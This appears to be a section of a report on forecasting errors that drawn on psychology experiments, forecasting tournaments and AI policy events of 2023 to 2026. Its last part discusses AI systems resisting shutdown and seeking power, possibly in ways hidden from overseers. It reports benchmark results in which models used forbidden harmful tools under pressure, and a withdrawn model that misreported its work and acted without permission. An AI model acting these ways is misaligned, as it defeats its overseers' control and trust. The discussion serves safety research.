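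Psychologists have found something similar in simpler tasks. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether taking another person's perspective helps people judge that person's thoughts and feelings. The researchers described some of the tests to 336 people online, and about 68% expected perspective-taking to improve accuracy. In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or tried to spot lies. Those told to put themselves in the stranger's place were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, than those given no special instructions. The loss was inconsistent across experiments, so the safer conclusion is that the instruction did not help.

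The participants in the next nine experiments knew something about each other. Some were couples, and others were strangers who had just had a conversation. They predicted each other's taste in films, jokes and art, or each other's opinions on questions such as whether the police should use whatever force is necessary. Perspective-taking again did not improve accuracy, and it slightly reduced accuracy on one of the three measures. Participants greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right, whether or not they had tried to take the other person's perspective.

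Eyal and colleagues distinguish between reducing a bias and becoming more accurate. Perspective-taking can weaken mirror-imaging, but people then need another basis for their predictions. The paper cites a study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' opinions better by assuming that their spouses always agreed with them. Suppose a foreign leader reacts the way an American analyst would in 60% of cases, and the analyst's theory of how the leader differs predicts the reaction correctly in 50%. The analyst will make more mistakes by relying on the theory than by mirror-imaging.

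Famous intelligence failures can hide this problem because in most of them the adversary did think differently from the analysts, so any move away from mirror-imaging looks like an improvement. Eyal and colleagues make the same criticism of psychologists who test perspective-taking using only topics where two groups are known to disagree. The French analysts who misjudged Putin would have needed to learn what he believed about Ukraine, and being told to think like him would not have taught them that.

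In one experiment with a realistic workplace setting, MBA students played either a manager who was sure of promotion or a partner in the firm who privately put the chance at 10%. Each pair held a twenty-minute appraisal meeting, and then each student predicted what the other thought. The predictions were only weakly related to the truth, with correlations of 0.30 at best, where 1 would be a perfect match. On all four questions, the correlation was lower among students who had been told to take the other's perspective. So people can act out a meeting and still misjudge what the other person thinks. This suggests that analysts using simulated interaction should pay more attention to what the group decides than to what any player says about the others' motives.

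In the last of the 25 experiments, people became more accurate when they could ask the other person about their views. Seeing what the other person saw can also help. In a related set of experiments, people estimated how a stranger had felt about each of 50 pictures. They did much better if they looked at the pictures themselves than if they watched the stranger's face, though they expected to learn more from the face than they did. An analyst can rarely interview a hostile ruler or a rival company's chief executive, but can often talk to someone who has worked for them or read the reports they received. Without such new information, thinking harder about an actor's motives is unlikely to justify deleting a scenario.

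*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". If events that an official calls 2% likely happen 10% of the time, even a soft filter based on that official's judgment makes their probability five times too low.

### How a motive makes a story more believable

The errors described so far come from mispredicting what people will do. A clear motive can also make a scenario seem more probable than it is, which puts scenarios without one at a disadvantage before anyone has examined the evidence.

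The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this in experiments published in 1983. They described a meek businessman, John P., who had once been convicted of smuggling and was now under police investigation, and asked 171 students to rank several possible findings by probability. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee. The other group's list instead included the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police.

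Like any added detail, the motive can only lower the probability, since John P. might have killed out of revenge or in self-defence. Yet students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more probable, giving it an average rank of 2.90, against 3.17 without the motive, where 1 meant most probable. Half of them ranked it above his being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw no motive. In similar problems, Kahneman and Tversky found that a motive had this effect when it explained the action well and seemed fairly likely, but would not have been the first to come to mind.

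The same thing can happen when analysts compare AI scenarios. "OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4" must be at least as probable as "OpenBrain loses control of Agent-4 because its chief executive hides a warning from the board to protect a share sale." The second may feel more plausible because it explains why someone would take the risk. An analyst who deletes the first for lack of a motive and keeps the second excludes every other way OpenBrain could lose control.

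Experience in forecasting did not prevent the error. In July 1982 Kahneman and Tversky questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% when the invasion was included as a possible cause.

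Kahneman and Tversky designed their questions to produce such errors, so the results don't show how often analysts make them in ordinary work. The change in John P.'s average rank was also small. But they found that asking about numbers of people instead of percentages reduced the error. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher answer to the second question. Only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, and 11% did when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. An analyst could use the same approach by imagining 1,000 companies in OpenBrain's position, estimating how many would lose control for any reason, and then estimating in how many of those an executive had hidden a warning.

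### Causes left off the list

Analysts who delete scenarios one at a time may assume that a line for "everything else" will make up for any mistakes. In *Fault trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people use such a line. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. Engineers use it to estimate how likely the system is to fail and why. If someone removes a branch, its probability should move to the "everything else" line, because the system can still fail in that way.

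When branches are left out of a fault tree, people don't move most of the missing probability to the catch-all branch for other causes. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from the tree. They also found that a cause seemed more important when it was split into two branches.

Suppose OpenBrain has lost control of Agent-4 and an analyst is estimating how likely each possible cause is. In this invented example, the analyst sees a full list and gives 30% to the managers' false beliefs, 25% to pressure from DeepCent, 20% to a technical accident, 15% to a dispute inside the company and 10% to everything else. If a colleague had already deleted the accident and the dispute because nobody would want either, "everything else" should rise to 45% to include them. If the analyst gives it only 20%, the other 25 points go to the two causes still listed,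 and the company may spend its money guarding against those two.

The effect on a forecast of the total risk can be worse. If the analyst estimates a yearly probability for each listed cause and adds them up, the total omits any probability from the deleted scenarios that wasn't moved to "everything else". The analyst may believe the filter is soft because the list still has a line for unlisted causes, but its effect on the deleted scenarios is much like that of a hard filter.

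*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tests three explanations for why people give too little probability to causes left off a fault tree. People might not think of the missing causes, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results suggested that the first is a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about categories adds to it in some cases. People give less probability to causes that come to mind less easily. This is a particular problem for scenarios without a motive, because a motive often makes a scenario easier to think of. For example, an analyst can list reasons for attacking a power grid in a minute, but may need an engineer to list the ways it could fail by accident.

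Splitting a branch can bias a forecast in the same way. If an analyst lists attacks by criminals, terrorists and foreign governments on three lines and puts all accidents on one, deliberate attacks will probably seem more likely than if they shared one line. Listing accidents in as much detail as attacks would remove this advantage, but the analyst would still have to decide how large the residual category should be.

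### Language models as stand-ins for the players

A simulated interaction takes several people, sometimes for an hour or more, and Green found that ten of them could cost as much as fifty hours of an expert's work. Language models could make this far cheaper by playing the chief executive, the board and the rival, and an analyst could run the same dispute hundreds of times overnight. Green's experiments suggest a standard that such simulations would have to meet before anyone used them to discard a scenario.

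A model's training data may include how a past conflict ended. Green could exclude people who recognised a case, but the real outcome might influence a model's answer without the model identifying the case, even if the names are changed. A fair test would therefore use conflicts that are still unresolved or began after the model's training ended. Green also recommended unresolved conflicts for tests with human players, which would also prevent anyone from writing the list of options with the answer in mind.

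Hundreds of runs may also contain much less information than they appear to. Combining Green's simulations helped because different groups made different mistakes. If a model wrongly predicts that negotiators will compromise, it may do so in nearly every run, and 95 settlements out of 100 would then reflect one repeated error. Using several models would help only if they predict people's behavior differently.

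The right baseline is a forecast from the same model when asked directly. If the simulated parties predict real decisions no better than that forecast does, the role play has added only detail. A vivid transcript in which every character has a sensible reason for avoiding disaster could make an analyst more confident for the wrong reasons, as the motive did in the story of John P.

An analyst can still use untested simulations to look for routes that a list of motives has not revealed. If three runs in a hundred end with OpenBrain losing control of Agent-4, the analyst should read those runs to see how it happened, but should not treat 3% as the probability. If none do, the result shows something about how the model plays its roles, but gives little reason to lower the scenario's probability.

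## AI companies and governments since 2022

Green's participants chose among outcomes that had already happened, whereas people who forecast AI must make their predictions before anyone knows the answer. Enough has happened since 2022 to check some of those predictions.

### A tournament on human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers with others of their own type, and later joined mixed groups to argue with the other side and forecast again.

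The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to judge the longer forecasts, so for those they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
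|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the typical member of each group put the probability above zero. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes.

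The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting each other, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so the result might not mean that better forecasters saw less danger.

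### Whether people would hand over control

Forecasters disagreed about whether people would put AI in charge of anything dangerous. Those with lower forecasts expected people to see the risk and refuse, and one team wrote in its summary that "a human will always be kept in the loop." One forecaster saw no reason to give an AI system control of nuclear weapons, arguing that delays in nuclear warfare make faster decisions useless and that a system that misread its sensors could start a war.

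Others expected people to hand over control to AI gradually because it would be efficient and convenient. They pointed out that armed forces want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and might bring AI into the decision because they wrongly believed it was less likely to launch by mistake. The sceptics, by contrast, were asking what a well-informed commander would want.

People can also have good reason to hand over control when others would suffer most of the harm. Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by letting an AI agent act without waiting for approval, but this creates a 1% annual chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If the company would have to pay for only $100 million of the damage from an accident, its own expected cost is $1 million a year, so it gains by dropping the approval step. The company can calculate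 its own costs correctly and still take this risk, even though nobody wants the accident.

This filter doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' low estimates. One team called the difficulty of killing almost everyone perhaps the most common argument against extinction, and the teams also disagreed about what an AI system would want. Superforecasters strongly doubted that extinction would occur even if human-level AI arrived. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their median estimate for extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1% when told to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070.

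The institute later brought together 22 people with extreme views. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the results. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they had hardly changed their estimates. The researchers looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might narrow the gap, but expected even the best of these to close it by only about one percentage point.

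Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of an AI disaster within the next thousand years on the scale of extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Karger also suggested that some of the disagreement may come from general beliefs about how well regulators respond to problems, which would make it partly a disagreement about what governments do.

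The sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. If that happened, they said, they would raise their estimate of extinction risk tenfold, to 1%. A soft filter allows this kind of revision because it makes the starting estimate low rather than zero, and evidence can't raise an estimate of zero.

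### How accurate the forecasters were

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

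*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another test with the same result as the tournament. In an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the other forecasters did. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

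The tournament's two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so neither group was simply pessimistic about technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended current trends. Those who did well on these questions were as worried about long-term risks as those who did badly, so the results give little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

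The settled questions, which were about things like test scores, prices and weapons, did not resolve the dispute over handing control to AI. But the error about capability matters to that dispute, because a more capable agent is worth more to whoever lets it act alone. In the approval-step example, removing the human had an expected cost to the company of $1 million. A forecaster who expected the agent to save only $500,000 a year would therefore have predicted that the company would keep the human in the loop. If the forecaster had expected savings of $2 million, the prediction would have been that the company would remove the human, even though its aims were the same.

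In 2026, companies sell AI agents because the agents need less supervision. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had described its Astra model as the state of the art at using a computer, browsing the web and writing software. OpenAI has also signed a contract to provide AI on the American military's classified systems. The sceptics' narrower prediction about nuclear weapons has held up better. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A forecaster would expect such an agreement when a danger is obvious and both governments would suffer from it.

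### "Nobody would connect it to the internet"

An older version of the same argument was that developers would isolate a powerful AI system from the world. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to a book by the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how sceptics used to object that nobody would be foolish enough to give such a system much freedom. The sceptics expected developers to let it communicate only with trained and suspicious gatekeepers.

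This is a recollection by opponents of the argument, who name no sceptic and give no dated forecast, so nobody can say how many people believed the argument or how confident they were. Companies clearly did not keep their systems in a sealed box. They connect them to the internet, let them run code and give them access to customers' email and calendars.

The supplement uses incentives to explain why companies connected their AI systems to the internet. A system that can't affect the world is safe, but it can't cure a disease or earn money, and a company that kept its system isolated would lose out to one that didn't. Connection looked unlikely when scenarios were filtered by whether anyone would want the outcome, because nobody wants a dangerous system loose on the internet. Considering whether companies would want each step would have predicted it, since each new connection makes the product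 more useful.

A defender of the old claim could reply that it was about dangerous systems, and that companies connect only systems they think are safe enough. Companies do sometimes restrict access to their most capable models. But this defence assumes that they can tell which systems are dangerous before connecting them, and evidence from 2026 casts doubt on that. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* refers to numerous recently disclosed incidents in which AI models had carried out hacking on their own. A developer that doesn't want a dangerous system online may still connect one because it misjudged the system.

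### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. He agreed to return late the following Tuesday. Any account of what someone would have predicted from incentives just before the dismissal is a reconstruction, so it deserves less weight than the tournament's recorded numbers.

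An analyst who considered the interests of "OpenAI" would have thought the dismissal very unlikely. ChatGPT was a huge success, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and employees were preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Removing the person most closely associated with the company's success would put all of this at risk.

But neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote. The company was controlled by a non-profit board, which had a legal duty to the organisation's mission and whose outside directors held no shares. Four of its members were enough to remove Altman. An analyst who looked up the governance rules, as Allison's bureaucratic politics model recommends, could have seen that profit would restrain these four much less than it would an ordinary board.

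That would have been a reason to keep the scenario, but hardly a reason to predict it. The directors' reasons were private. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that they had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. As with the Kremlin's plan to invade Ukraine, people close to the organisation could sincerely have said that nothing was planned.

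Incentives explain Altman's return much better. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had shares that would lose much of their value if the company fell apart, and Microsoft's offer would let them leave without giving up their careers. The outcome was still less certain than it looks now, because talks about his return had broken down on the Sunday, when the directors appointed a different interim chief executive.

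The directors seem to have misjudged this response. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board had lost trust in Altman and did not expect dismissing him to destabilise the company. An incentive filter would have helped the directors, because they needed to ask what the employees and Microsoft would do next.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

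In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. According to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute is evidence about whether people would hand over control to AI. The tournament's sceptics expected people to insist on limits, and Anthropic did, but the government tried to remove them.

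Manifold's prediction market *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) opened before the designation and listed several possible outcomes, including the government using emergency production powers to compel the company. The market's 97% probability for the designation dates from after it was made, so it doesn't show how likely traders had thought it was beforehand.

Prediction market prices from just after the announcement are more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column reported that traders gave the designation about a 28% chance of surviving in court. According to the column, the government had undermined its case by planning to use Anthropic's models for another six months and signing a substantially similar contract with OpenAI.

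The column also discussed how much damage the designation could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have cut the company off from Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres, without which it could not have stayed among the leading AI developers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft each owned about a tenth of Anthropic, and together they had at least $100 billion that depended on its success. The column predicted that they would lobby for a narrower rule covering only work on military contracts. After a brief fall in the odds, traders still gave Anthropic an 83% chance of reaching a valuation of $500 billion during 2026.

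The legal forecast has fared worse than the commercial one. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's report on Anthropic's request for a rehearing. The traders had given this outcome a 28% chance, so the ruling alone is weak evidence that they were wrong. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November that a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

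Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market in November worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. The traders were right that the designation would not ruin the company, but a boom in AI shares could have led to the same result even if the column was wrong about the lobbying.

### Two models withdrawn in June

A few months later the government went further, which seemed to contradict its own policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had said it would drop the previous administration's export controls on AI because they would have "stifled American innovation", according to a Just Security article. In the spring of 2026, President Trump delayed an order setting up voluntary reporting on advanced models. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), he said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. The order he signed on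 2 June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

On 12 June the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic then needed US government approval before any foreign national could use either model, and the public lost access to both. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of the export laws.

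Four days earlier, on 8 June, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argued that the courts would immediately frustrate any attempt to require permits for AI models without plausible backing in law. That may well be correct, but Commerce used an existing law. A few paragraphs later, the essay had mentioned export controls as an example of the coercive power that the new order lacked. A forecaster who took the argument about courts as a reason to rule out compulsory approval would have overlooked that route.

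The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) did better. When Trump signed the order, its author had argued that the supposedly voluntary testing programme amounted to compulsory approval, and on 26 June declared this analysis correct. The author was judging their own prediction, and the withdrawal came through a different law from the order. But the forecast was right about the result, because the author paid more attention to the powers the government was acquiring than to its promise not to use them.

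The motive is still disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the trigger was apparently a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Given the government's quarrel with Anthropic, Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. If informed observers can't establish the motive after the event, the lack of an apparent motive gave forecasters little reason to rule the step out beforehand. The February designation was better evidence, since it showed that the administration would use an unusual legal power against Anthropic.

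Treating the government as a single actor would also have misled a forecaster. Just Security mentions press accounts of months of debate inside the administration over the June order. Officials responsible for security can want a model withdrawn while those promoting American technology want to sell it abroad. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that foreign customers would now hesitate to commit to American AI, although the government's own export programme was meant to encourage them to do so.

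The government relented. Tech Policy Press reported that within about two weeks Commerce had let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and both models were fully back on 1 July. An analyst who had weighed the harm to American exports could have expected this retreat. But officials kept the power they had discovered. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, then waited until July for permission to release it widely. OpenAI's compliance was easy to predict because it had just watched a rival lose two products. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the government's unpublished framework covered.

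At OpenAI in 2023 and in both of the government's moves against Anthropic, incentives were a poor guide to the opening decision but a better guide to the reaction. A few people could make the opening decision for reasons outsiders didn't know, while the reaction involved investors, employees and rival companies whose stakes an analyst could estimate in dollars. A reaction is also easier to forecast because the opening decision is already known. Three cases that drew attention because they were surprising can't establish a rule, but they suggest asking how many people must agree to a step and whether outsiders know what those people want.

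### A finished model that OpenAI did not release

The filter can also wrongly exclude cautious decisions if forecasters assume that no company in a race would give up a product it could sell. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

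The decision fits OpenAI's commercial interests reasonably well. Customers have little use for an agent that misreports its own work, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could take a model off the market. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, which reduced what it lost by scrapping the earlier model.

This makes the episode weak evidence about how much OpenAI values safety for its own sake. An analyst might start out thinking that the company is equally likely to be safety-minded or purely commercial. If a safety-minded company would shelve such a model 80% of the time and a commercial one 60%, the decision raises the chance that the company is safety-minded from 50% to only about 57%. That chance would have risen much more if OpenAI had held back a model that customers trusted and regulators had already approved.

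The commercial explanation is also easy to give in hindsight, since revenue and pressure from rivals would have explained a release just as well. Developers still release nearly every model they finish, so a forecaster could reasonably have given a cancellation a 3% or 4% chance.

### Rivals who asked to slow down

Earlier that month, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also backed the call. These people run competing companies, and Musk and Altman had fought each other in court.

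The call for a slowdown is unsurprising, because asking for one is different from slowing down. Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to ask for a rule that binds them all, and they can keep racing in the meantime without contradicting themselves. A forecast that the companies would pause alone would have been wrong, but nothing about the race made a joint appeal unlikely.

Critics say leading AI companies favor rules that protect their own position. In November Amodei proposed legislation for the leading developers, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. The Just Security essay had made a similar argument about voluntary rules in June. It said leading companies have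 invested billions of dollars and would welcome a partnership with the government that let them help decide who counts as a trusted partner and keep competitors out.

Some of Amodei's proposals fit this theory better than others. Outside testing costs roughly the same for large and small developers, so it would be a greater burden on small ones. But Amodei also suggested that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. That would mostly slow the leader and give rivals time to catch up, so it is an odd request from a leading company that only wants protection. It makes more sense if the company fears what the race will lead to or expects to fall behind.

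A company can both want protection and fear the race, and a public appeal commits it to so little that it doesn't show which motive is stronger. The companies' lobbying will be more informative once legislators start drafting. A company that mainly wants protection should support licensing and testing but quietly try to weaken the waiting period, while one that mainly fears the race should defend the waiting period even when it has the best model.

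## When the actor is an AI system

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters also applied the incentive filter to AI itself. Some doubted that an AI system would have any reason to kill people, even if its makers lost control of it. For forecasting purposes, a system wants an outcome if it tends to choose actions that bring that outcome about, so forecasters can assess this argument without deciding whether AI systems have feelings.

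### Reasons to harm people

In Hadshar's summary, forecasters who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe argued that AI systems would have no ill intent and might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. They also pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that killing them would take an AI great effort for little gain. Forecasters who disagreed thought an AI might act against people before they could shut it down, or harm them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

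| Argument | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI systems won't have ill intent | The outcome: no system would want people dead |
| Killing remote populations would cost too much | A step: the last stage of extinction isn't worth the effort |
| An AI might get its resources from space | A step: it could avoid competing with people |
| An AI might act first to prevent shutdown | A step: staying on helps it do something else |
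| An AI might use up resources people need, or make the Earth too cold for them | A step: people die as a side effect |
| AI systems might fight each other for resources | A step: people die in a conflict between others |

The claim about ill intent is the weakest of the sceptics' arguments because it rules out only an AI that wants people dead, and every argument on the other side could be true of an AI with no ill intent. The point about remote populations is better because it compares what an AI would gain from a particular step with the effort it would take. But it is an argument against extinction, and hardly affects the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity. That may be one reason superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 less than a fifth of the probability they gave the smaller catastrophe.

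The argument also assumes that an AI would have to seek out people in remote places to kill them. If it cooled the whole planet, perhaps because computers run better in the cold, those people would die even if it never considered them. The argument about space is also incomplete, because an AI would need a great deal of energy and material from Earth before it could gather resources elsewhere.

### Why different goals could favour the same steps

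The shutdown argument is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of such steps: self-preservation, protecting one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If the idea is right, a forecaster could predict something about an AI system without knowing its final goals.

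*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that seeking power often helps a system get results that training rewards. Developers who try to train this behaviour away by penalising it whenever they see it might therefore teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

Alexander Turner and colleagues made the best-known mathematical argument for convergence, which is based on counting options. In a simplified version, an AI system can end up in any of ten states. It can reach nine of them only if it keeps running, and the tenth is being switched off. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest, there is only a one in ten chance that it ranks being switched off highest. All the other possible goals give the system a reason to avoid shutdown, although they may have nothing else in common.

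Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that designers could make the same count favour shutdown. Suppose they replace the "off" state with 91 harmless states that the system can never leave, each with a slightly different way of counting sheep. Of the 100 states there are now, 91 are harmless, so entering that group is best for 91% of goals. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, this gives developers an easy way to retire a dangerous system. But if the count fails here because any sensible system would see the 91 states as much the same, it was also a poor guide to whether a system would avoid shutdown. Training also doesn't pick goals at random, so an action that is best for most possible goals may not be best for the goal a particular system has.

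Thorstad's other main objection is that people who use the argument conflate three claims: that power may be useful for many goals, that agents with those goals may pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Evidence for the first claim isn't enough to establish the third. Nearly everyone has a use for money, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that agents may tend to keep their options open but points out that disempowering people could remove some options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

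Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. In Tarsney's model, power is useful for most goals, but an analyst who doesn't know a system's goals often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, more computing time would help with some goals and access to a laboratory with others. The prediction that a system will seek power is stronger when the system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. So convergence may be of little help in predicting what an AI agent will do in ordinary situations, and of more help in the rare situation that worries forecasters most. *The Veto Variable* also calls a tendency of unknown strength "an incentive, not a prediction", though it defends a version of the argument.

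These doubts are a reason to lower a forecast, and an estimate that Hadshar cites shows how much they could lower it. The researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would seek power by 2070 in ways that cause something like $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gave 65% to the necessary systems becoming possible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and 65% to some of the unsafe ones then seeking power on that scale. The product is about 14%. A reader persuaded by Thorstad might cut the last figure to 10%, which would reduce the product to about 2%.

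### A forbidden shortcut

Russell imagined an AI system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o about this plan, it rejected the plan on moral grounds. Thorstad argues that models with this much understanding are less likely to make such crude mistakes. But a model's answer to a question about a plan may differ from what it does when its work is going badly.

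In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested how models behave, on the assumption that a model has no malice or secret aim and its only goal is to finish its task. Each of 979 scenarios gave the model two tools for the job, one safe and one harmful. The model had instructions not to use the harmful tool and an explanation of the damage it would cause. The safe tool always failed, with an error message about a fault elsewhere in the system. The model could keep trying the safe tool, give up or use the forbidden one.

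The researchers then sent up to twelve messages of increasing urgency. They ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources and threats to replace the model. A model failed if it used the forbidden tool at any point. The table gives the failure rates of five of the twelve models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool |
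|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When asked, the models in PropensityBench said more than 99% of the time that the forbidden tool was off limits. Yet GPT-4o, the model that gave Thorstad the right answer about cancer, broke the rule in nearly half the scenarios. This shows that an analyst can't learn what a model will do just by asking it what it should do. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o would have carried out Russell's plan, because the stakes in PropensityBench were lower than giving everyone tumours.

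The models' behaviour without pressure was also a poor guide to their behaviour under pressure. Without pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 failed about equally often, but under pressure Gemini failed six times as often. Threats to replace the model raised the failure rate, as instrumental convergence would predict. But deadlines and financial losses also raised it, and they don't threaten the model's survival, so the results aren't specific evidence of a self-preservation motive.

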